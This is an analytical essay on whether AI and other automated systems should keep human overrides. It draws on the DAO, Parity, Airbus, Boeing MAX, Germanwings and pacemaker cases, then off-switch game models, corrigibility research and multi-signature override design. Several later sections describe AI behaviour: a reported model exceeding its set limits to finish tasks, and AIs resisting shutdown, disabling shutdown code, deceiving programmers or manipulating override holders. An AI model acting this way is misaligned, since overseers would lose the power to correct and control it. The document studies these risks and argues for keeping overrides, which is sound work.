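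The remaining option was a hard fork, a change to the network's rules that older software does not accept, and it took effect on 20 July. In *Hard Fork Completed*, Buterin (2016) reported that the fork moved about 12 million ether into a contract from which investors could reclaim their money, and that roughly 85 per cent of miners had joined the new version. The 12 million included the ether that the friendly hackers had rescued, so it was much more than the thief took. The fork worked by moving balances and left everyone else's transactions alone, although Fortune called it a full rollback of the malicious transactions.

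In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) wrote for the foundation that "no decision is the right one" and that no single body could make it. Those who refused the fork kept the old blockchain, on which the transfer never happened, going under the name Ethereum Classic. Their declaration of independence defends its immutability.

Nobody repaired the DAO itself. The Ethereum community bypassed the seal by changing the records of the network that the contract ran on. It could do that because the attacker had to wait, and because many of the people who had to agree had money in the fund or feared for the value of their ether.

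### The Parity wallets

The next large accident had the opposite outcome. Parity Technologies, a software company, offered wallets that required several people to sign before money could leave. Each wallet was a small contract that relied on a shared library for nearly everything it did, and the library's address was permanently written into the wallet's code.

Parity put a new version of the library on the blockchain on 20 July 2017, after thieves had exploited a flaw in the old one. According to the law firm Proskauer, the company did not initialise the library, so anyone could claim technical ownership of it. A user warned Parity about this in August, but the company did not act in time. In November someone with the username devops199 called the initialisation function, became the library's owner and then used its self-destruct function. Sophos quotes Parity's count of 587 affected wallets,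 which held 513,774.16 ether, then worth about 170 million dollars.

Everyone soon knew what had happened because devops199 reported it himself. Nobody had stolen anything, and the owners still had their keys. But the wallets pointed to an address that no longer held a program, and nobody could repair them by pointing them elsewhere.

The seal made the harm permanent, because no one could restore the library. A defender of sealing could still fairly say that the seal did not cause the failure, since the library would have kept working if it had not had a kill switch that a stranger could claim. That is a good argument against careless overrides.

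Parity proposed several ways to do so. The blog Hacking Distributed (2017) examined the general idea behind them, which was to let the creator of a deleted contract install any new code at the old address. A dishonest creator could then delete a contract that people trusted and replace it with one that stole their funds. In 2018, *EIP-999* proposed a much narrower change, which was to install a patched copy of this one library that nobody could claim or kill. One participant in the discussion called it the "least evil" of the options, while another compared such proposals to court cases because each one sets a precedent.

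By 2019 Parity's developers had argued unsuccessfully for a fork, though the company's Jutta Steiner thought a recent upgrade to Ethereum had strengthened their case (Fortune, 2019). According to a post on the exchange MEXC's site, the money was still frozen eight years after the accident and the community had accepted none of the proposals. This source is weak, but there is no sign of a later rescue.

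The frozen ether was about 0.5 per cent of the supply, whereas the DAO had held about 14 per cent. Parity's users also faced no deadline, and the DAO fork had already split the community once. Still, the Parity fault was at least as well understood as the DAO's, and its victims were no more to blame. Outsiders seem more likely to break a seal to correct an error when the error hurts more of them.

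### When flight computers are wrong

Aircraft have far shorter deadlines. On an Airbus A330, the pilots' controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. In normal operation the computers also keep the aircraft within safe limits of speed, pitch and roll, whatever the pilot does with the stick, so the pilot has only a partial override when they intervene.

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air-data units began to send out false readings. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of Australia's transport safety investigators, explains why the other two units did not prevent the upset. The plane's computers compared three measurements of the angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If either of the two main readings suddenly differed from the others, the computers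 instead used a stored earlier value for 1.2 seconds. This almost always worked, but if a second false spike came 1.2 seconds after the first, the computers could accept it as real.

Two minutes after the fault began, the computers reacted as if the nose were dangerously high and pushed it down. The captain pulled back on his stick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It then responded normally, but lost 690 feet before it began to climb back. A second, milder dive followed within three minutes. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously, mostly because they were not wearing seat belts and hit the ceiling.

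The pilots noticed straight away that something was wrong but could not diagnose it. They received contradictory stall and overspeed warnings, along with fault messages that scrolled too quickly to deal with. According to the ATSB, none of the messages before the first dive pointed to a problem with the flight controls. The crew used a satellite phone to call engineers in Sydney, who could see that one air-data unit was common to the faults but could not at first suggest a fix. The captain flew by his standby instruments and landed at the nearest suitable airport about 50 minutes after the first dive.

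There are still good reasons to limit what pilots can override. The ATSB knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours in which this flaw had changed an aircraft's path, and thought it very unlikely that it could have caused anything worse. The same computers reduce the crew's workload and stop pilots from stalling or overstressing the aircraft. When Chesley Sullenberger landed an Airbus A320 on the Hudson River in 2009 without engine power, he could pull the stick fully back without risk of a stall. A brief, partial loss of override may well prevent more deaths than it causes, provided that engineers can correct faults between flights. Airbus did so here by giving crews a procedure for the fault and later redesigning the calculation for the whole fleet.

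Boeing's 737 MAX had an override, but it was hard to use in time. Its MCAS software repeatedly pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated too steep an angle. Two switches could stop MCAS from moving the tail, but the pilots' manuals had not mentioned MCAS, and a false reading also set off several confusing alarms. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Another crew had the same fault on the first aircraft's previous flight, used the switches and landed safely. The pilots in the second crash also used the switches, but by then they were flying so fast that they could hardly turn the wheel that moves the tail by hand. Regulators grounded the fleet until Boeing had changed the software.

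### The cockpit door

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required airlines to fit cockpit doors that could withstand bullets and blows. On the Airbus A320 of Germanwings Flight 9525, cabin crew could request entry by typing a code on a keypad. They also had an emergency code in case the pilots had collapsed, which sounded a buzzer in the cockpit for 15 seconds and then, if nobody responded, unlocked the door for five seconds. But anyone inside could cancel the request, as often as they liked, by moving a switch to LOCK, which disabled the keypad for five minutes. Without that switch, a hijacker could have entered by forcing a flight attendant to reveal the code.

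On 24 March 2015, the captain of a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. According to the BEA, France's air accident investigators, the co-pilot, who was seriously mentally ill, then set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet and kept the door locked. About three and a half minutes later, the captain asked to come in. He called on the interphone, and someone knocked and then hit the door hard. A little over six and a half minutes after his first request, the aircraft hit a mountain in the Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

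The captain only needed to reach the controls, not to diagnose or repair anything. The designers of the cockpit door had assumed that any attacker would be outside the cockpit, so the door kept the captain out just as it would have kept out a hijacker.

The BEA considered several remedies, including a fingerprint reader for the crew, a key for pilots to carry when they left the cockpit, and a door behind the lavatory so that pilots could use it without leaving the protected area. It recommended none of them because each would have weakened security or added cost for little gain, and it judged attacks from the cabin to be the greater threat. European regulators instead advised airlines to keep two people in the cockpit at all times. The BEA saw some benefit in this but noted that suicides had occurred with two pilots present and that the extra person could also be a danger.

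The judgement about the door may be right, but it is hard to check because nobody knows how many hijackings such doors have prevented or discouraged. The same difficulty affects all the accidents described here. A crash or a frozen fortune makes the news, while an abuse that a seal prevented leaves nothing to report. These cases can show how a seal blocks correction, but not how often it does so or whether seals do more harm than good overall. The benefits of open systems are underreported too, since a fault that operators quietly fix rarely makes the news.

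### A device that doctors can update

In August 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration approved new firmware, the software built into a device, for pacemakers made by Abbott's subsidiary St. Jude Medical. The FDA's *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2017) describes flaws in models that communicate by radio, which an attacker could in theory have used to make a pacemaker run too fast or drain its battery. Abbott knew of no case of this happening.

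Fox Business' *Abbott Releases New Software Updates to Protect Pacemakers From Hacking* puts the number of implants eligible for the fix at about 465,000, and ePanorama, a technology blog that cites the BBC, adds 280,000 outside the United States. Patients did not need surgery. Mathias (2017), in *FDA*, reports that the update took about three minutes at a clinic, where a doctor held a wand over the implant. The pacemaker kept pacing the heart at a fixed rate while the new firmware loaded, so the engineers had given it a safe state for repairs.

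Updating was also risky, since about 3 in 100,000 of the company's devices had stopped working completely during earlier updates. If that rate held for all 465,000 eligible patients in the United States, about 14 pacemakers would fail, while the attacks that the update was meant to prevent had so far harmed nobody. Abbott therefore advised doctors to discuss the update with each patient and install it if they thought it appropriate. Waiting could be reasonable for someone whose heart would stop without the device.

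A pacemaker with no radio would not have had this flaw, but it would have been harder to monitor and adjust, and a later software fault might have meant an operation for every patient. Abbott kept access to the device but required a doctor to be in the room, with the wand against the patient's chest. This kept out remote attackers while still letting doctors correct faults.

### Why an AI will probably need correction

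Engineers wrote the rule that failed on Flight 72, and once they knew where to look, they could read it and see the gap. A modern AI model learns most of its rules from examples, and many different goals can fit the same examples. In an experiment that Lauro Langosco and colleagues published in 2022, an agent earned a reward for reaching a coin in a simple video game. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. The agent had learned to play well but to pursue the wrong goal, and nothing in its training record would have shown this.

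More tests reduce this problem without removing it. Suppose that a system fails at a given kind of task with probability *f* each time. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a single failure is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

A system that fails at a rate of 3/*n* has about a 5 per cent chance of passing *n* tests without a failure. A developer who has seen 10,000 tests without a failure therefore can't confidently rule out a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a system doing a million tasks a day would fail 300 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the real work, and they resemble it less over time because users find new purposes for the model, other companies connect new tools to it, and attackers study it.

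OpenAI found a fault of this sort in one of its own models, which could work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, after the usual tests, a small number of staff used the model under monitoring. They found that, to finish a task, it sometimes went beyond the limits they had set. The tests had missed this because they were designed for models that give up sooner.

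OpenAI paused access to the model, which stopped the harm, and then reviewed the records of the model's actions. Each action could look acceptable on its own even when the whole series was not. The model also became worse at retaining its instructions as a session went on. The company turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to retain instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows an entire session and can pause it until a person has reviewed it.

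Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted behaviour, and OpenAI judged the behaviour they missed to be of low severity. It then resumed limited internal use. When OpenAI published its account on 20 July, it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in several weeks.

This is OpenAI's report on its own work, and it gives no rates that an outsider could check. The replays were also imperfect, since a model may act differently each time. But it is fairly clear that OpenAI inspected the model's records, stopped the model and modified it. If OpenAI had kept only the power to stop the model, as the developers of TEE_HEE did with their agent, it would have had to choose between a useful model with a known fault and no model at all. Without inspection, it might not have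 learned of the fault until someone outside the company complained.

A supporter of sealing could accept all this and still propose to seal the system after its makers have tested and used it for a while. OpenAI's experience gives this plan some support, because limited, monitored use revealed the fault before the company gave more people access to the model.

Anyone adopting such a plan must decide how long to wait. The long-horizon model had passed its tests and showed its fault only in use. Parity's library ran for more than three months before anyone destroyed it. Airbus developed the A330's flight controls in 1991 and 1992, with peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations, but the flaw in the angle-of-attack calculation first made an aircraft pitch down in 2008. A trial period would have had to last about 15 years to catch it, and Airbus could correct it then only because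 it had kept the power to change the software.

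## How much an override is worth

Nobody can count the abuses that seals have prevented, so we can't work out from a list of accidents how much operators lose by giving up an override. A simple model can't give the answer either, but it can show which quantities matter. The best-known model comes from related research on whether an AI would have reason to let people switch it off.

### The off-switch game

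Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagine a robot that wants to do what is best for one person but isn't sure what that is. It is considering a single action, whose value to her is U. The robot can:

- act at once, bypassing her, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- tell her its plan and wait, so that she can let it go ahead (U) or switch it off (0).

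Suppose the action has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to her and a 20 per cent chance of costing her 30. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

If it waits, and she knows the action's true value and chooses rationally, she allows the good action and stops the bad one:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The override is therefore worth 6, which is the expected loss she prevents. Deferring to such a person is never worse than the robot's best choice without her, whatever the numbers:

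E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Here E means the expected value. The left side is the expected value when a person chooses after learning U, and the right side is the expected value when the robot chooses beforehand. Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0, its average can't be smaller than the average of U or 0. The two sides are equal only when the person's knowledge could not improve the decision, for example because the action is certain to be good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with a standard theorem that free information never has a negative expected value for a rational decision-maker.

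The override has this value only because the person's choice depends on U. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, regardless of what it was about to do, waiting would yield 1 and acting at once would yield 2.

A designer deciding whether to seal a system can do the same calculation using his own beliefs about U. His beliefs may differ from the AI's, since an AI can be sure an action is good when its designer is not.

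### When the person makes mistakes

People sometimes stop good actions and allow bad ones. If the person does each with probability e, deferring yields

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 30 × e = 8 − 14e

This beats acting at once, which yields 2, as long as e is below 6/14, or about 0.43, so the override would be worth having even if she were wrong in four cases out of ten.

That generous limit depends on the system being quite unreliable. If only 1 per cent of its actions are bad instead of 20 per cent, acting yields 9.6 and deferring yields 9.9 − 10.2e, so the override is worth keeping only if the person errs less than about 3 per cent of the time. This is why the nuclear rule against interrupting a protective action makes sense, provided the action is that reliable.

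The same error rate for every decision is also a crude assumption, because people tend to be more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a "noisily rational" person, who allows the action with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U/β))

A larger β makes her choices more random. With β = 10, she allows the good action in the example 73 per cent of the time and the bad one only 5 per cent of the time. She is wrong in about 22 per cent of cases overall, yet deferring to her yields 5.6. If she made mistakes at the same overall rate regardless of the stakes, deferring to her would yield 4.9.

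Some people should not have an override at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler does not. For a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the gain from deferring:

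gain = σ² × s − |μ| × C

In this formula, s measures how strongly the person's willingness to allow the action rises with the action's value, and C is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot gains more from deferring when it is less certain, but gains less when she overrules it for no good reason.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that making a robot as uncertain as possible, so that it always defers, would make it much less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of beliefs and human irrationality, and finds that five statistics determine the robot's choice. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that the irrational person in the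 2017 model unrealistically tries to make things as bad as possible. In their model, the person reasons well within limits, and the robot stays under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants.

### Adding abuse

The off-switch game has no villains. The following extension is only an illustration, and it adds the danger that led some designers to propose sealing. Suppose that keeping the override open for one decision gives someone a chance a of abusing it, at a cost H. Assume also that a seal would prevent all such abuse, that abuse is independent of honest mistakes, and that the cost of abuse is on the same scale as the other values. Keeping the override is then better than sealing the system and letting it act when

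8 − 14e − aH > 2

If the honest operator errs 10 per cent of the time, aH must stay below 4.6. If H is 1,000, which is a hundred times the benefit of a good action, the chance of abuse, a, must be below 0.46 per cent. The table gives the highest tolerable chance of abuse for other values.

| Operator's error rate | H = 100 | H = 1,000 | H = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 4.6% | 0.46% | 0.046% |
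| 30% | 1.8% | 0.18% | 0.018% |

These limits apply to a single decision, which makes them look strict. If the chance of abuse is counted once across a thousand decisions, an operator who errs 10 per cent of the time adds 4,600 through the override. Even if abuse were certain and caused a loss of 1,000, the gain would be larger. Anyone who estimates the chance of abuse therefore has to say whether it is per decision, per year or over the system's life.

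The harm also depends on which power the operator keeps. An operator who can only stop the system may be able to do little more than withhold its benefits. If that makes H about 10, the off switch is worth keeping as long as the chance of abuse is below 46 per cent. H would be much higher for a hospital that depends on the AI from minute to minute. But in many cases the same fear of abuse could justify giving up the power to modify a system while keeping the power to stop it.

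Assuming that a seal prevents all abuse overstates the value of sealing, because someone could plant a hidden loyalty in the system before it is sealed. A designer who suspects this should subtract that risk from the value of the sealed system as well.

### Faults that last

Now suppose the system runs for 20 years instead of making one decision. There is an 80 per cent chance that its design is sound and it produces 10 a year, and a 20 per cent chance that it has a fault and loses 30 a year. If operators can't override it, its expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 a year, or 40 over 20 years, but a faulty system would lose 600.

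If operators can stop the system, the fault does harm only until they find it, after D years. If they can also repair it, it produces 10 a year from then on. The expected values are:

- with the power to stop only, 160 − 6D
- with the power to stop and repair, 200 − 8D

| Fault found after | Sealed | Stop only | Stop and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40 | 154 | 192 |
| 5 years | 40 | 130 | 160 |
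| 20 years | 40 | 40 | 40 |

These figures leave out abuse, the cost of repairs and the risk of mistakenly stopping a system that has no fault. In this example, keeping only the power to stop gives three-quarters of the gain from keeping both powers, however long the fault takes to appear. The power to inspect also matters, because operators who can see inside a system may find the fault sooner.

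The risk of abuse also grows over time. A chance of 0.46 per cent a year adds up to almost 9 per cent over 20 years. With H = 1,000, the expected loss is about 88. That would nearly cancel the benefit of an off switch if the fault took five years to find.

But a designer can postpone the choice by running the system with an off switch for a year and sealing it if no fault appears. If a fault always appears within the year, this plan is worth 154 before any loss from abuse, compared with 40 for sealing at once. If only half of all faults appear within the year, the plan is worth 97.

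The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this kind of choice in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Developers who build on a wild valley can't restore it, but if they leave it alone this year they can still build next year. Arrow and Fisher showed that when people will learn more before then, comparing only today's expected benefits makes development look too attractive. Preserving the valley has an extra value, now usually called option value, because it lets people act on what they learn. Sealing an AI resembles building on the valley, so waiting may be better even if sealing has a positive expected value, such as the 40 in the example.

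This argument assumes that nobody behaves differently because the override exists. But a nuclear deterrent, for example, may fail because an adversary knows its owner could still call it off.

### Lock-in

Twenty years may be far too short for an advanced AI. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AI able to do the mental work people do could preserve detailed goals almost perfectly. An institution run by such AI could pursue those goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years if it had enough power to keep outsiders from overthrowing it. Human institutions drift because their founders die and successors reinterpret their wishes. Digital systems can keep many exact copies, correct copying errors, and compare a later version with the original.

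Lock-in greatly increases the loss from an early mistake. In the example, a fault in a sealed system causes a loss of 30 for every year the system runs, so the total has no upper limit. If operators can repair the fault after five years, the loss stops at 150.

A defender of sealing can answer that a long future also gives bad operators more opportunities. At 0.46 per cent a year, the chance that someone has abused the access reaches about a half after 150 years. If that person can then seal the system, leaving it open also leads to lock-in, but later. So keeping access open forever isn't safe unless the yearly risk of abuse keeps falling. But this is a poor argument for sealing a system early, when its makers know least about its faults and there has been little time for anyone to abuse the access.

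### When the AI is sure and wrong

These calculations all assume that the override works when the operator uses it, but an AI might prevent that if it has a reason to. In the off-switch game, a robot that is certain its action is worth 10 expects only 9 if it waits for an operator who errs 10 per cent of the time, so it bypasses her. Its designer, who still sees a 20 per cent chance that the action will lose 30, values the operator's override at 4.6. An override is therefore most valuable to people when the AI is confidently wrong, which is also when the AI has the least reason to respect it.

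Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* analyses a case where the mistake is a programming error. An AI can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In 10 per cent of cases, a programmer has reversed a sign in the AI's goal, so it counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. A person tells it to take the safe action, but it takes the risky one anyway. This loses 50 in 5 per cent of cases, which lowers the expected value by 2.5, and the AI's gains in other cases can't make up for it.

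Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help if the AI decides whether to follow it, because the reversed goal also gives it a reason to carry on. If the programmers instead build in a rule that it always obeys the instruction, the person can order the safe action and then shut down any AI that disobeys. That plan has an expected value of 0.9. But if the AI can find a route to its goal that avoids the point where the shutdown button works, the expected value becomes negative again.

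The off-switch theorem assumes that the AI's beliefs about its goal are sound. Carey's example is consistent with the theorem, but it shows why nobody should rely on that assumption for a switch meant to deal with faulty AI. Carey would make the last-resort button a small module, simple enough for engineers to verify, and would give the AI no incentive to remove it and a small incentive to keep it.

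*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) studies what happens when an AI is wrong about what people care about. A robot that always follows orders can never do better than the person giving them. A robot that infers what she wants from her orders, and sometimes disobeys, does better if she isn't perfectly rational and its model of her is right. In the paper's simulations, robots whose models left out things the person cared about disobeyed too often, and some would have done better by obeying. Robots whose models included everything she cared about plus some irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary, but still did better than blindly obedient ones.

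Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the robot follows every order and checks whether its model would have led it to obey a person's first order. If it would often have disobeyed such orders, the robot should remain obedient. In the simulations, a trial of ten orders helped robots with incomplete models and didn't hurt the others. But Carey points out that if the robot can't tell two actions apart and always performs the worse one, it may predict every order during the trial and still do harm afterwards. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

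### When the AI knows more

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely.

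| User's system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which yields 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs older code without asking and waits only with newer code, the average rises to 1.75, because running the older code captures the gain of 3 and risks a loss of only 1. The assistant therefore bypasses the user even though she is perfectly rational and they have the same goals.

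A better-informed user can get less deference. In a second example, giving the user more detail about her system makes it best for the assistant to consult her less often. The extra detail helps her make better use of one type of code when the assistant consults her, so the assistant should handle the other type without her. The expected benefit to both rises from 1 to 4/3, while her control falls. More information can't reduce the benefit if both play optimally, but it can if she ignores what she could infer from the assistant's choice to consult her.

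Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer to the user without loss if it can tell the user everything it has observed. If it can send only a limited set of messages, this is not guaranteed, and allowing one more message can make it defer less. This strengthens the case for keeping the power to inspect an AI as well as the power to stop it. It also suggests that a very capable AI may often know things that its operators can't absorb in time, even if it isn't sealed.

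### Reasons to close the door

The robot in these games tries to serve a person, but *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers an AI whose goal may be wrong. An override is of little use with such an AI, because its default incentive is to keep running and keep that goal. It may disable its shutdown code, deceive its programmers or build another AI without a shutdown button, even if it knows they meant to give it a different goal.

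Soares and colleagues want a goal that makes the AI shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. The AI should otherwise do its normal work, and any new AI it builds should obey the button too. An obvious approach is to reward the AI for its work until someone presses the button and for shutting down after that, but the second reward is difficult to set.

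Suppose the AI gets a reward of 10 for working and expects someone to press the button half the time. It can reliably block the button, but doing so reduces its reward to 9. If it gets c for shutting down, leaving the button alone yields an average of 5 + c/2, so it blocks the button if c is below 8. If c is above 10, it prefers to make somebody press the button, perhaps by behaving so alarmingly that its programmers have to. Soares and colleagues prove that both problems arise in general when the reward for shutting down is too low or too high.

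A designer can try to set the reward so that the AI is indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. But such an AI also has little reason to protect the button. In one of Carey's examples, it avoids the button because it can gain a trivial amount by using the button's parts for something else.

Soares and colleagues argue that penalties for deception are not much better, because they encourage the AI to look for ways of misleading people that the penalties don't cover. They compare the penalties to a refrigerating element added to a toaster to stop it burning bread, which they consider the wrong way to fix it. Uncertainty isn't always enough to make an AI accept an override either. An AI told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

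In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that such arguments show as much as people often claim. Staying switched on may help an AI achieve one of its goals, but it may have others, such as respecting people's wishes, that give it reason not to resist. To support fears of catastrophe, the argument must also show that an AI would resist shutdown even when it was about to cause a catastrophe that would defeat many of its own goals. Some language models have interfered with shutdown in laboratory tests, but Thorstad notes that the leading study involved no serious harm and that clearer instructions greatly reduced the behaviour.

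Thorstad also describes asking his dog to drop something unpleasant that it wants to eat. The dog drops it, because what it prefers depends on whether he asks. An AI could likewise prefer to work until somebody tells it to stop. But designers would still have to keep the AI from avoiding the request, as a dog might by running out of earshot.

### Recent attempts at a solution

Several recent proposals put shutdown ahead of other benefits instead of weighing it against them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that no single reward can meet all the requirements of Soares and colleagues in every setting of a broad class. It instead gives the AI separate rewards in a strict order, with safety before the task. Benavoli and colleagues similarly give a shutdown instruction absolute priority, so no amount of useful work can outweigh it. The priority depends on what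 the person has said, so the AI can keep working when she wants it to. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that such a rule is hard to learn from examples of people's preferences.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to alter an AI's goal so that the AI accepts updates to that goal. Unlike the off-switch game, the method is meant to work with any goal, so designers don't first have to make the AI care about what people want. An extension is supposed to make the AI build systems that accept updates too.

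*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops the idea of giving an AI the main goal of being switched off, which Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson also defend in *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024). The AI does useful work only because it can't yet achieve that goal. Conitzer would put it inside two barriers, with an off button between them. The inner barrier should be just weak enough that any dangerous ability lets the AI reach the button. For example, a single visit to a certain website could shut it down, so an AI that gained free access to the internet would go there first.

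An AI of this kind could work as a safeguard even if its operators had given up their own off switch. But it would stop only once it had become too capable, and an AI with modest abilities can also do harm. Conitzer also worries that it might cause damage to get itself switched off, or that people might come to depend on it before it found the button. They might also respond to each shutdown by making the button harder to reach. His informal proof that the method prevents dangerous AI assumes that designers foresee every dangerous ability, that abilities don't jump suddenly, that the AI really presses the button, and that people then stop building stronger systems.

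Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that an AI that cares about human welfare would have no reason to destroy humanity but might manipulate the few people who hold the override. If five people among eight billion hold it, harm to those five hardly affects the total welfare that the AI is trying to increase. They could still have a working override and never decide to use it. Clark restricts the argument to AI that regards its goals as settled and sees no value in being corrected, and admits that nobody knows how common such systems will be. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its conclusion depends heavily on how the AI adds up welfare.

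If Clark is right, sealing an AI would remove one motive for manipulation, since the AI would not need to influence operators to keep them from stopping it. But sealing would remove that motive by giving the AI the freedom from correction that it might otherwise have manipulated them to get.

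## Overrides with limits

Designers who distrust operators can limit an AI system's override instead of choosing between full access and a total seal. They have to decide what the override may do, who must agree to use it, when it works, and who can see that someone has used it. A bank can limit access to its vault in the same ways, by giving two managers different keys, fitting a lock that opens only during working hours, and leaving a camera running. The managers can still get in together, but neither can easily rob the bank alone.

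### Stopping and redirecting

In the coup scenarios, the danger came from people who could redirect a system by giving it orders or changing its code, not from people who could only stop it. A stop-only override therefore gives an abuser less power, but it helps honest operators only if the system can be stopped safely. If an AI were flying an airliner with no pilots aboard, cutting it off in mid-air would crash the plane, so an override that did only this would help a murderer but not an honest operator. If the override worked only on the ground, nobody could correct a fault in flight. It is better to decide in advance what happens after the stop. Garmin has sold a system of this kind for small aircraft since 2020. If the pilot collapses, a passenger presses a button, and the system lands at an airport that it picks and the passenger can't choose. A similar button on an airliner would let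 a hijacker do little more than divert the flight, provided that the landing system had its own software and sensors and didn't share the AI's fault.

Supply on a power grid has to match demand from second to second, but if an AI that sets the output of power stations stops, the stations can keep running. Automatic controls at each station correct small imbalances, and human dispatchers can take over the schedule, as long as they stay in practice and the AI hasn't left the grid in a condition they can't manage. An override that also switched off the stations would be far more dangerous, because hospitals' generators eventually run out of fuel and engineers may need days to restart the grid. The override should therefore stop only the AI, which has a safe state even though the grid as a whole doesn't.

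### Sharing the key

Suppose that five people hold keys to an override. Each has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt and a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable in an emergency, and these chances are independent. If the override needs three signatures, corrupt holders can abuse it when at least three of the five are corrupt:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

The 10 is the number of ways to pick three people out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to pick four. Replacing 0.05 and 0.95 with 0.1 and 0.9 gives the chance that three or more are unreachable, in which case nobody can use the override.

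| Signatures needed | Risk of abuse | Risk of failure to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Going from three signatures to two raises the risk of abuse by about 2.1 percentage points and lowers the risk of failing to act by about 0.8. If an emergency is as likely as an attempt at abuse, two signatures are better when failing to act does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as abuse. That is plausible for stopping a system that has a safe state, since a needless stop loses some work and a missed one may kill people. For changing the system, abuse is usually the greater harm, because a corrupt change can turn the system against people, while an honest repair can wait once someone has stopped the system. So a designer could let any two holders stop the system and require three or four to change it.

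Corrupt holders might also refuse to sign when they should. If they always refuse, each holder is unavailable 14.5 per cent of the time, and the risk of failure rises to 2.4 per cent if three signatures are required and 0.2 per cent if two are. This slightly strengthens the case for a lower threshold for stopping.

The weak point is the assumption that the holders are independent. All five may answer to the same boss, or to the same country's courts and police. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a single event compromises all five, the risk of abuse with three signatures rises from 0.12 to 1.1 per cent, and requiring all five signatures can't bring it below 1 per cent.

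This can happen even when the holders are honest. In February 2025, attackers stole about 1.5 billion dollars in ether from the exchange Bybit, whose wallet required several signatures. They tampered with the web page the signers used to check transactions, so the signers approved a theft that looked like a routine transfer. Requiring several signers adds little protection when they all rely on the same web page.

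### Two people and a code

Around 1960, Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist from Los Alamos, helped inspect NATO airfields where allied pilots sat in planes loaded with American nuclear weapons. The only American control at one airfield in Germany was a young sentry with a carbine. Agnew asked him what he would do if the pilot tried to take off without permission. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

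American engineers soon developed a better answer, the permissive action link. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, defines it as a device that prevents arming or launching until someone enters a prescribed code. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, two people must enter different codes at about the same time. On later models, entering too many wrong codes disables the weapon.

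Some warheads also have a command disablement system, which lets a person on the spot destroy essential parts without an explosion. This override can only stop the weapon, and a disabled warhead is an obvious safe state. Nobody can use the system to attack anyone, though a saboteur could use it to disarm their own side.

The codes work alongside a two-person rule for handling weapons. Two people must be present, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. A similar rule for changes to an AI should not count a second engineer who approves them without reading them.

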